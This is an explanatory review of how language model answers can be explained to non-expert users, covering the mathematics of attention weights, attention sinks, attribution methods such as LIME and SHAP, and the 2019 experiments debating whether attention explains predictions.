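# Explaining language model outputs to non-expert users: attention weights, their limits and the alternatives

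## What counts as an explanation of a model's answer, and how it is judged

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots, programming assistants and many search engines run on such models. Users can read the answer but not the calculation behind it, which consists of billions of arithmetic operations on unlabelled numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated systems understandable to people, have proposed many ways to show users why a model answered as it did. These include colouring words in the question, adding a written reason, a link to a source or a confidence percentage, and displaying the model's layers.

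One of the earliest proposals was to display attention weights, numbers that the model already computes as it processes a text. Because they require no extra computation and point to particular words, many researchers took them as a ready-made explanation. In 2019 a dispute began over whether they explain anything, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the replies. The dispute is partly about mathematics and partly about what "explanation" means. How accurately a display describes a model does not determine how much it helps a lay user, meaning someone who uses a model's output without training in machine learning.

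### From question to answer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers, a neural network design from 2017. When a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. After the last layer, it converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.90 for "Canberra" and 0.06 for "Sydney" (treating each name as one token). It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The pick usually involves some chance, which is why the same question can get different answers.

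Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Without it, the list of numbers at the question mark would contain no information from "Australia". Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares each position with itself and every earlier position, and gives each of these an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weight sets how much information the head takes from that position, and the weights used for one position add up to 1. One head might put 0.55 on "Australia" and 0.30 on "capital" and spread the remaining 0.15 over the other tokens. The head combines information in those proportions and adds the result to the numbers at the current position (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

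Anyone who wants to show attention weights to a user has a large number of them to deal with. A stack of 6 layers with 8 heads each, the size that Cho and colleagues give for the original design, yields 48 separate sets of weights for one text, and current models are far larger. The weights also cover only part of what each layer does. A second component, the feedforward network, transforms the numbers at each position separately, and no attention weight records that step.

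### One answer in seven formats

The model has answered "Canberra". An interface could accompany that one word with any of the displays below. The scores and wordings are invented.

| Format | What the user sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention display | The question, with "Australia" in dark shading (0.55) and "capital" in lighter shading (0.30) | The attention weights of one head, or an average over many |
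| Attribution highlight | The question, with "capital" darkest (0.80) and "Australia" close behind (0.75) | A separate calculation that estimates how much each input token influenced the answer |
| Self-explanation | "Canberra is the seat of the federal parliament." | The model, which writes it as further text after the answer |
| Reasoning trace | "The question asks for the capital, not the largest city. Sydney is the largest. Parliament sits in Canberra." | The model, which writes it before the answer |
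| Cited source | A link to an encyclopedia article on Canberra | A search system attached to the model, or the model itself |
| Uncertainty mark | "90% confident" | The token probabilities, a comparison of repeated runs, or the model's own statement |
| View of internal states | The leading candidate at successive layers: "city", then "Sydney", then "Canberra" | A tool that decodes the numbers inside the layers |

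An attention display and an attribution highlight look the same on screen because both colour words, so a lay user cannot tell which kind of number the colour represents. An attention weight is an intermediate value in the model's calculation, whereas an attribution estimates a word's effect on the output.

A model writes a self-explanation after its answer, using the same next-token process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has no access to a record of how that process produced the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so the model can draw on it when generating later tokens. The trace may therefore be part of what causes the answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

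Strictly speaking, a cited source and an uncertainty mark don't explain why the model answered as it did. A source gives evidence about Canberra, and a percentage suggests how far to trust the answer. They are on the list because they could fill the same spot on the screen and serve much the same need. Views of the model's internal states are at the other extreme. The best-known family, called logit lens, shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer, but Cho and colleagues note that such tools often require a deep background in machine learning.

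### Computing attributions

The most direct way to score a token is to delete it, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If deleting "capital" lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.90 to 0.10, then "capital" scores 0.80. Gradient methods instead calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with words missing, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its score. SHAP uses a method from game theory that treats tokens as players in a team and averages how much each one changes the output when it joins every possible combination of the others.

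All of these methods have practical limits. Gradients require access to the model's internals, which the companies behind many leading models don't provide. Calculating SHAP exactly requires running the model on every subset of tokens, which takes 128 runs for the seven-token Australian question and more than a billion for a thirty-token text. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) calls the exact calculation infeasible for longer inputs, so in practice people estimate it. LIME is faster, but its scores can change from one run to the next, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this instability as documented.

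A more awkward problem with deletion is that a capable modern model may guess the missing word, even in an unnatural question such as "What is the of Australia?" Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models continued to predict whether a text was positive or negative after the experimenters had removed every word that expressed a sentiment. A low score for a deleted word can therefore mean either that the word did not matter or that the model inferred what was missing.

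### Faithful, plausible, useful

The seven displays can be judged against the minimum standard for a good explanation in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023). An explanation should be relatively faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for what that person is trying to do. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to a reader. Usefulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls utility, is whether it helps a person do something measurable, such as catch an error or predict what the model will answer next time.

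The Canberra answer shows that plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness don't always go together. "Canberra is the seat of the federal parliament" is a plausible reason. But suppose the model answered as it did only because "capital of Australia" and "Canberra" appear side by side in thousands of its training texts. The reason is then unfaithful, and it also does little for a user who can't check it. A printout of every number in the calculation would be perfectly faithful, but no one could read it. Bibal and colleagues make this point about the whole debate, noting that if we ignore the reader, the most faithful explanation is the black-box model itself. The link to the encyclopedia may have had nothing to do with the cause of the answer, but it is still useful because the user can follow it and check the answer.

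How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the user wants to know. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and outputs an explanation based on blood counts and hormone levels, when the prediction actually depends on the weekday of the appointment. A physician who finds the explanation sensible will accept a bad prediction. In another example from the paper, a student asks for the value of 5!, and the faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the number 120. The student would learn nothing from that, but would learn from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 written out.

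Both of those cases are hypothetical, but Liao and Vaughan reproduce a real one from tests of an early version of GPT-4. When asked to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, the model used the masculine noun. Its explanation was that the masculine is usually the default. It then listed teacher among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun and again gave the masculine default as its reason. Each answer sounds fine alone, but a user who relied on the first session to predict the second would have been wrong.

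Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for the physician, and for anyone who wants to know whether a model is biased. It seems too strong for a user who only wants to know whether Canberra is the capital. The paper also suggests that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of the model's reasoning, and an argument can be sound however the model reached its answer.

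Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, and can time and score people at a task, but they have no list of the true causes of a model's answer to check an explanation against. Most tests therefore look for counterexamples by changing the input in a way that should matter if the explanation were true, then checking whether the output changes accordingly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that no method may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead.

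### Over-reliance and under-reliance

For a lay user, an explanation is useful mostly for deciding whether to accept the model's answer. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to a user who sees them with one of two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
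| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 15/20 = 75% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | 2/80 = 2.5% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Correct decisions | 78 + 5 = 83 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

The user accepts 93 of 100 answers with display A and 78 with display B. With A, the user makes three fewer correct decisions than with B and accepts more than twice as many wrong answers. Accepting everything without reading would give 80 correct decisions, so A adds very little. Yet A would probably look better in an experiment that measured only acceptance or asked people how much they trusted the model.

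The total number of correct decisions can also mislead, because it depends on how accurate the model is. If each display's error rates stay the same but the model is right 95 times in 100, display A yields about 94 correct decisions, display B yields 89, and accepting every answer yields 95. Whether B's extra caution is worthwhile then depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Accepting a wrong drug dose is more serious than needlessly rechecking a restaurant tip.

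### Lay users, specialists and developers

Developers, who build models or software on top of them, need to find out why a fault occurs, repair it and decide whether a system is ready for release. They want detail about the internals and can spend a day on one failure. A specialist such as a doctor or lawyer knows the subject but usually not the model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving doctors an overview first and then the specific evidence, because clinical reasoning follows that order. For patients and other end users, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) recommends simple explanations that fit their culture and support informed consent. Liao and Vaughan add people who are affected by a model's output but have never used the model, such as someone a search engine describes falsely. These people need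 to know what they can do about it.

How plausible an explanation seems also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary in a diagnosis may impress a patient, while a doctor would spot flawed reasoning or an invented finding. A plausibility score therefore means little unless we know who gave it. Showing people how a model works does not always help either. Liao and Vaughan cite their earlier work, in which people who were shown the internals of even a simple linear model were less able to notice its mistakes.

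The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of what a layperson can use in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). The case involved a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data went into the decision. For a credit profile, it could be enough to state how far different data would have changed the result. The case concerned credit scoring under the EU's data protection regulation, not a language model, but a table of attention weights is much more like the formula the Court rejected than the statement it said could be enough.

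## What an attention weight measures: the mathematics

An attention weight has an exact definition, so we can use arithmetic to settle part of the dispute over whether it explains an answer. How much a weight influences the answer depends on the information it multiplies and on what the rest of the model does with the result. The weight alone doesn't show either of these. Most of the examples below use only two or three tokens, so readers can check them by hand.

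### The formula

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give the output of one attention head in its standard form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row for each position in the text. The head computes all three from the lists of numbers that the previous layer produced, using three sets of multipliers learned in training. Each row of Q is a query, each row of K a key and each row of V a value. Queries and keys determine how much information moves between two positions, and values determine what that information is.

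Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of positions. The head computes each score by multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results. d is the number of entries in a query, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing simply because the queries are long. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. Scores of 0, 0.41 and 0.92 become 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which total 5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In models that generate text, the head also sets the weight of every later position to zero. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

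Softmax gives every position except those blocked ones a weight above zero, and the weights in a row always add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant. The calculation of the weights does not use V.

### Weight times value

Suppose that each value is a single number and that the three tokens have the values 4, −1 and 0.1.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
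| Second | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The output is 0.55. The third token contributes least, although it receives half of the attention and would have the darkest shading in an attention display. The first token contributes most, despite having the smallest weight. The second token lowers the output, which the display can't show because attention weights are never negative.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In a real model, each value is a vector (a list of numbers). They wrote the head's output as a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's last transformation. They then scored each token by the size of its term, measured by the norm ‖αf(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. In the table above, the scores would be 0.8,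 0.3 and 0.05.

They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages using BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many of these studies use. Earlier work had found that BERT places especially large weights on commas, full stops and a marker that separates two paragraphs. Measured by norms, these tokens contributed little, because their large weights were paired with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, while its weights hardly varied with word frequency. Raw weights will therefore tend to overstate the contribution of punctuation and common words such as "the".

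The norm also has a weakness, because it measures a vector's size but not its direction. The second token's −0.3 becomes 0.3. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores, even though they cancel each other out.

### Different weights, same output

A head can also produce the same output from quite different weights. If three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2, and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. The middle token looks least important in one display and most important in the other, but the following layers receive the same number. Infinitely many other sets of weights also give 2, because moving weight from the middle token to its two neighbours in equal parts does not change the average.

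Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is normal for long texts. If a value vector has 64 entries, as in BERT, then a known output gives 64 equations for the weights, and the rule that they total 1 gives one more. A text of 66 tokens has 66 unknown weights, so the equations no longer have a single solution. The same is true of any text with at least two more tokens than the value vector has entries. With a 1,000-token prompt, the weights at the last position could vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the head's output. The weights can vary less when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

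The same paper proposes a remedy called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out and keeps the part that affects the output. Both sets of weights above reduce to 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7, which again give an output of 2 but add up to 0.86 instead of 1. Effective weights can also be negative, so a user could not read them as shares. Brunner and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights in BERT and found them identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. The high weights on the separator in the middle layers disappeared under effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using norms.

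Two later papers dispute parts of this. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention is no longer a set of shares, and defines an "efficient" version that is still one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues' proof considers only the second half of the formula, where the weights multiply the values. A head must compute its weights from queries and keys, and the size of the keys limits which weights it can produce. Real weights may therefore be easier to identify than the proof suggests.

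The model computes one particular set of weights for a given text, but that doesn't justify a sentence like "the model answered Canberra because this head attended to *capital*". Most readers would take this to mean that the answer might have been different with less weight on "capital", and the proof shows that this need not be so. Experiments that alter the weights are needed to find out how often this reading is wrong in trained models.

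### Layers mix the tokens

In the first layer, an attention weight on the position of "Australia" is a weight on the word itself. Each layer, starting with the first, adds information from other words to the numbers at that position. A weight on the same position in the tenth layer therefore applies to a mixture of information from "Australia" and other words.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vectors in BERT. A token typically accounted for 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last layer, the original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions, and a simple trained transformation could recover 93% of the original tokens. Labelling a late position with its original word is therefore a simplification, but it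 has some basis.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace late weights back to the input words. Take a text of two tokens and a layer with these weights:

| | From token 1 | From token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A layer adds the result of attention to the numbers already at each position. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention weights with a table that gives each position a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other position. The second row becomes 0.3 and 0.7, and the first stays 1 and 0.

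When this layer is applied a second time, position 2 takes 0.3 from position 1, which contains only token 1. It also keeps 0.7 of its own content, of which 0.3 came from token 1 in the first pass, and that adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Token 1's share is therefore 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51 and token 2's is 0.49, whereas the raw weights of the second pass are 0.6 and 0.4. For a real model, rollout first averages the heads in each layer and then multiplies the tables of all layers in the same way.

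Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn to see how much it mattered, then compared the results with the last layer's raw weights and with rollout. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, they used gradients for the comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout was better in both cases, but its correlation on the reviews was too weak to be of much use.

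Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in today's chatbots, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. In the two-token example, ten passes would give token 1 a share of 97%, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended a correction. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a competing method, notes that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities. Rollout would therefore colour the Australian question identically for "Canberra" and for "Sydney". On a set of reading-comprehension questions, an adapted rollout scored 23.1 for precision, against 73.7 for the competing method.

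Abnar and Zuidema also described a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each input word. Bibal and colleagues note that attention flows, unlike raw weights, are Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores on which SHAP is based. But the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length of a prompt multiplies the computation by sixteen. Neither rollout nor flow accounts for the size of the values or for the feedforward networks between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation contains, not for what happens to the model's internal numbers.

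### Attention sinks

In many heads, most of the weight falls on a token that carries almost no information, called an attention sink. It is usually the first token of the text, often a marker that the software inserts and the user never sees. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured this in three sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The share of heads with a strong sink, meaning an average weight of more than 0.8 on the first token, was 46% in the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (405 billion).

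A widely discussed explanation is that the weights must total 1, so a head with nothing useful to add for the current word still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a tiny value vector has little effect. Barbero and colleagues looked at one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head places its weight there and passes on a large vector. Otherwise it places its weight on the opening marker, which has the smallest value vector, and passes on almost nothing.

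*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require attention sinks. In the task it studies, the model must act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise. A one-layer model that performs this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position.

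Leaving the hidden marker out of a display can make a mostly idle head appear to focus strongly on a few words. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on the marker, 0.11 on "Australia", 0.06 on "capital" and 0.03 on the rest. If the interface omits the marker and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, "Australia" rises to 0.55 and "capital" to 0.30.

Leaving out the sink is not always safe either. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors at the sink are three to ten times smaller than typical ones but tend to point slightly against the others, so the sink may subtract a little from the head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a second type of sink, which has value vectors of normal size, collects content from the text and distributes it to other positions. High weight alone doesn't distinguish the two types.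 *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens that combine a high weight with a small value vector.

Even an empty sink affects the result, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. In the example with values 4, −1 and 0.1, the third token contributes only 0.05, but deleting it raises the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, and the output from 0.55 to 1.0. Barbero and colleagues observed something similar in Gemma 7B. When they changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the opening marker. They argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from blending all its tokens together.

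### Billions of weights

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, or 16,128 in total. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first position has one weight, the second has two and the last has 1,000, which makes 500,500 weights per head. The whole model computes about 8.07 billion weights. A display limited to the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, would still include about 16 million.

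An interface therefore has to condense these weights, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over heads counts an idle head as much as an active one, while taking the maximum lets a single head determine a word's colour.

In newer models, many layers have no such weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that only 24 of the 93 layers in the released configuration of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, use attention of the kind described here. If each of those 24 had 64 heads, the 1,000-token prompt would produce about 770 million weights. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a store of fixed size, so these layers cannot look up individual earlier tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases and found that such mixed designs are becoming more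 common. Other models use sparse attention, where each position has weights for only some earlier tokens. For these models, a complete list of the attention weights would omit much of how information moves between words.

### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

If weights are a poor measure of influence, the obvious alternative is an attribution method. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares the two in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model has one layer with several heads, and a final step that uses their output to classify the input as positive or negative. The paper derives formulas for what gradients and LIME would show for this model.

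The gradient for a token is its attention weight multiplied by the sum of two effects, averaged over the heads. One is the effect of the token's value on the verdict. The other is the token's effect on its own weight, which is larger the more its value differs from the average. Because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, the two will often agree to some extent. But the sum can be negative or close to zero, and then even a heavily weighted token has a negative or near-zero gradient.

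LIME replaces words with a placeholder and observes the output. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, the score of a word in a long text is approximately

1.5 × (αv − α′v′)

Here α is the word's weight and v is its value, measured by its effect on the verdict, and α′ and v′ are the same quantities for the placeholder in that position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the values 4, −1 and 0.1 give scores proportional to 0.8, −0.3 and 0.05, the numbers in the last column of the table above.

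The paper illustrates the difference with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". "Popular" had the highest attention weight, whether the weights were averaged over heads or reduced to their maximum. The other methods gave different results, and LIME and one of the gradient methods gave "questionable" a negative contribution. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods reveal more than the weights do. Their proof covers a single layer without the feedforward network, and they caution that approximation errors could build up in deeper models. Still, if attention weights are misleading in such a simple case, adding layers is unlikely to make them more reliable.

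### The limits of one score per word

Attributions also have a mathematical problem. LIME fits an additive linear formula, which predicts the output as the sum of the word scores plus a constant. People tend to read SHAP values and gradients the same way, expecting that removing a word with a score of 0.3 will lower the output by 0.3. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer cannot behave like this, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

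The argument uses a review that only repeats the word "perfect". An additive model adds the same amount to its output for each repetition, but a transformer does not. Every "perfect" has the same value vector, and the attention weights sum to 1, so the head's weighted average is that same vector, however many times the word appears. All positions therefore leave the first layer with identical contents, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the output for "perfect perfect perfect" is the same as for "perfect".

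The proof assumes that the model has no information about word order, which real transformers have. Leemann and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial reviews in which the correct output was a sum of word scores. When they tested the models on repetitions of "perfect", the outputs were almost constant. A simpler network without attention learned the sum well.

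One proposed method gives each word two scores. The value is the word's effect when it stands alone, and the importance is how much weight it carries relative to the other words in the text. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very little importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When up to ten random words were removed from a text, the method predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

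Ordinary highlights can still be useful despite this result. A SHAP score can summarise a word's average effect in one text even if the model is not additive. Experimenters tested how well each method ranked words by deleting the words and measuring how the output changed, and SHAP performed as well as the two-score method. Shading mainly shows a ranking, and one score per word can be enough for that. It misleads users who add up the colours, for example by assuming that two darkly shaded words matter twice as much as one, or that the answer would stay the same if several pale ones were removed.

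## Tests on models: do attention weights explain predictions?

Very different weights can produce the same output, but the mathematics doesn't establish how often they do in trained models, or how badly this would mislead someone who reads the weights as reasons. In 2019, several research groups ran experiments to find out. Most used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A single attention layer on top gave each word one weight and passed the weighted average to a classifier. These models have only one set of weights per text, so the researchers didn't have to choose among heads and layers. This made the experiments cleaner but less informative about transformers.

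### Correlating, shuffling and replacing weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both on recurrent networks that classified texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

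They first compared the weights with gradients and with deletion scores, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order. For film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two thirds of pairs, where chance would give half. For posts about hockey and baseball it was about 0.1, little better than chance. The correlations between weights and deletion scores were similar or lower. On nearly every dataset, gradients and deletion scores agreed with each other much better than the weights agreed with either.

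The recurrent network seemed to be the main cause. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ for the film reviews rose to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the weight on a word applies to a summary that also includes information from the words around it, much as in a late layer of a transformer.

To test their second expectation, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the typical change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched, text by text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put a high weight on "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same output. They found similar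 alternatives for many texts. The clearest exception was discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that the predictions in such cases depend on a few strongly indicative words.

They acknowledged that gradients and deletion scores are not a ground truth, and that irrelevant words, whose order is arbitrary, could also have lowered τ. But such words should then have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion scores too. Another weakness is that the alternative weights came from a search, so the trained attention layer might never have produced them.

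### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They examined only whether the weights correctly rank, by importance, the vectors that enter the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

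Erasing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights explain predictions. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision. This is surprising because the models applied their final attention layer to whole sentences, and most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then erased weights from the largest downwards until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few erasures. For comparison, they also erased them in order of gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight. They tested recurrent models and convolutional ones, which combine each word only with its close neighbours. In every model, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some models, the decision for a typical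 text did not flip until nearly all the weights were erased.

A decision can flip late even when the attention weights rank the words correctly. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the model can still answer correctly without the most important one. But this redundancy affects both rankings equally, and the gradient ranking still did better. When Serrano and Smith removed the recurrent or convolutional part, so that each vector stood for a single word, decisions flipped much sooner and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Both this study and Jain and Wallace's suggest that attention weights are most informative in models that hardly mix information between words, which are the least like a transformer.

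### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model's attention layer and its other parts adapt to each other during training, so weights inserted from outside don't fit the rest of the model. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent network.

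The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
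| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The first test gives every word the same weight (second row of the table). If a model does almost as well this way, it hardly needs attention, so shuffling its weights proves little. F1 fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both, and they are not in the table. One was the set of hockey and baseball posts, on which Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

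The second test trains the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary for that reason alone. They varied little for film review sentences but a lot for discharge summaries without diabetes, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those summaries. This is only a limited defence of attention as an explanation, because two equally accurate models would show a user different highlights for the same summary.

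In the third test, a simpler model processes each word in isolation and has to use weights supplied from elsewhere. The recurrent model's weights worked better than equal weights or weights the simple model learned itself, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't establish that the recurrent model based its own decisions on those words. A doctor's list of relevant terms might also have helped the simple model, without describing how any network works. The test supports using attention to identify relevant words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

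The fourth test corrects what Wiegreffe and Pinter saw as the flaw in the search for alternative weights. They trained a complete second model, the adversary, to give the same predictions with weights as different as possible, instead of altering the weights for one text at a time. On a scale from 0 to 0.69, the adversary's weights differed from the originals by more than 0.4 on all four datasets, with no real loss of accuracy. So working models with quite different weights exist, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights of a strongly divergent adversary to the simple model. On both film datasets, it did worse with these weights than with equal weights, but on the anaemia dataset it did as well as with the original weights.

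Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They cautioned anyone who expects attention to give "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The two sides disagreed less about faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest.

### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, traced the disagreement to the choice of task. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, it computes each word's attention score from that word's vector and some fixed parameters. The weight then scales the word's contribution, and the model can do without it. When the model also receives a question, the weights depend on the question, and the model needs them to find the relevant part of the text.

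Their measurements fit this account. Training and running a model with equal attention weights lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 90.7% to 89.9%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. In one translation task, the score dropped from 31.3 to 20.9.

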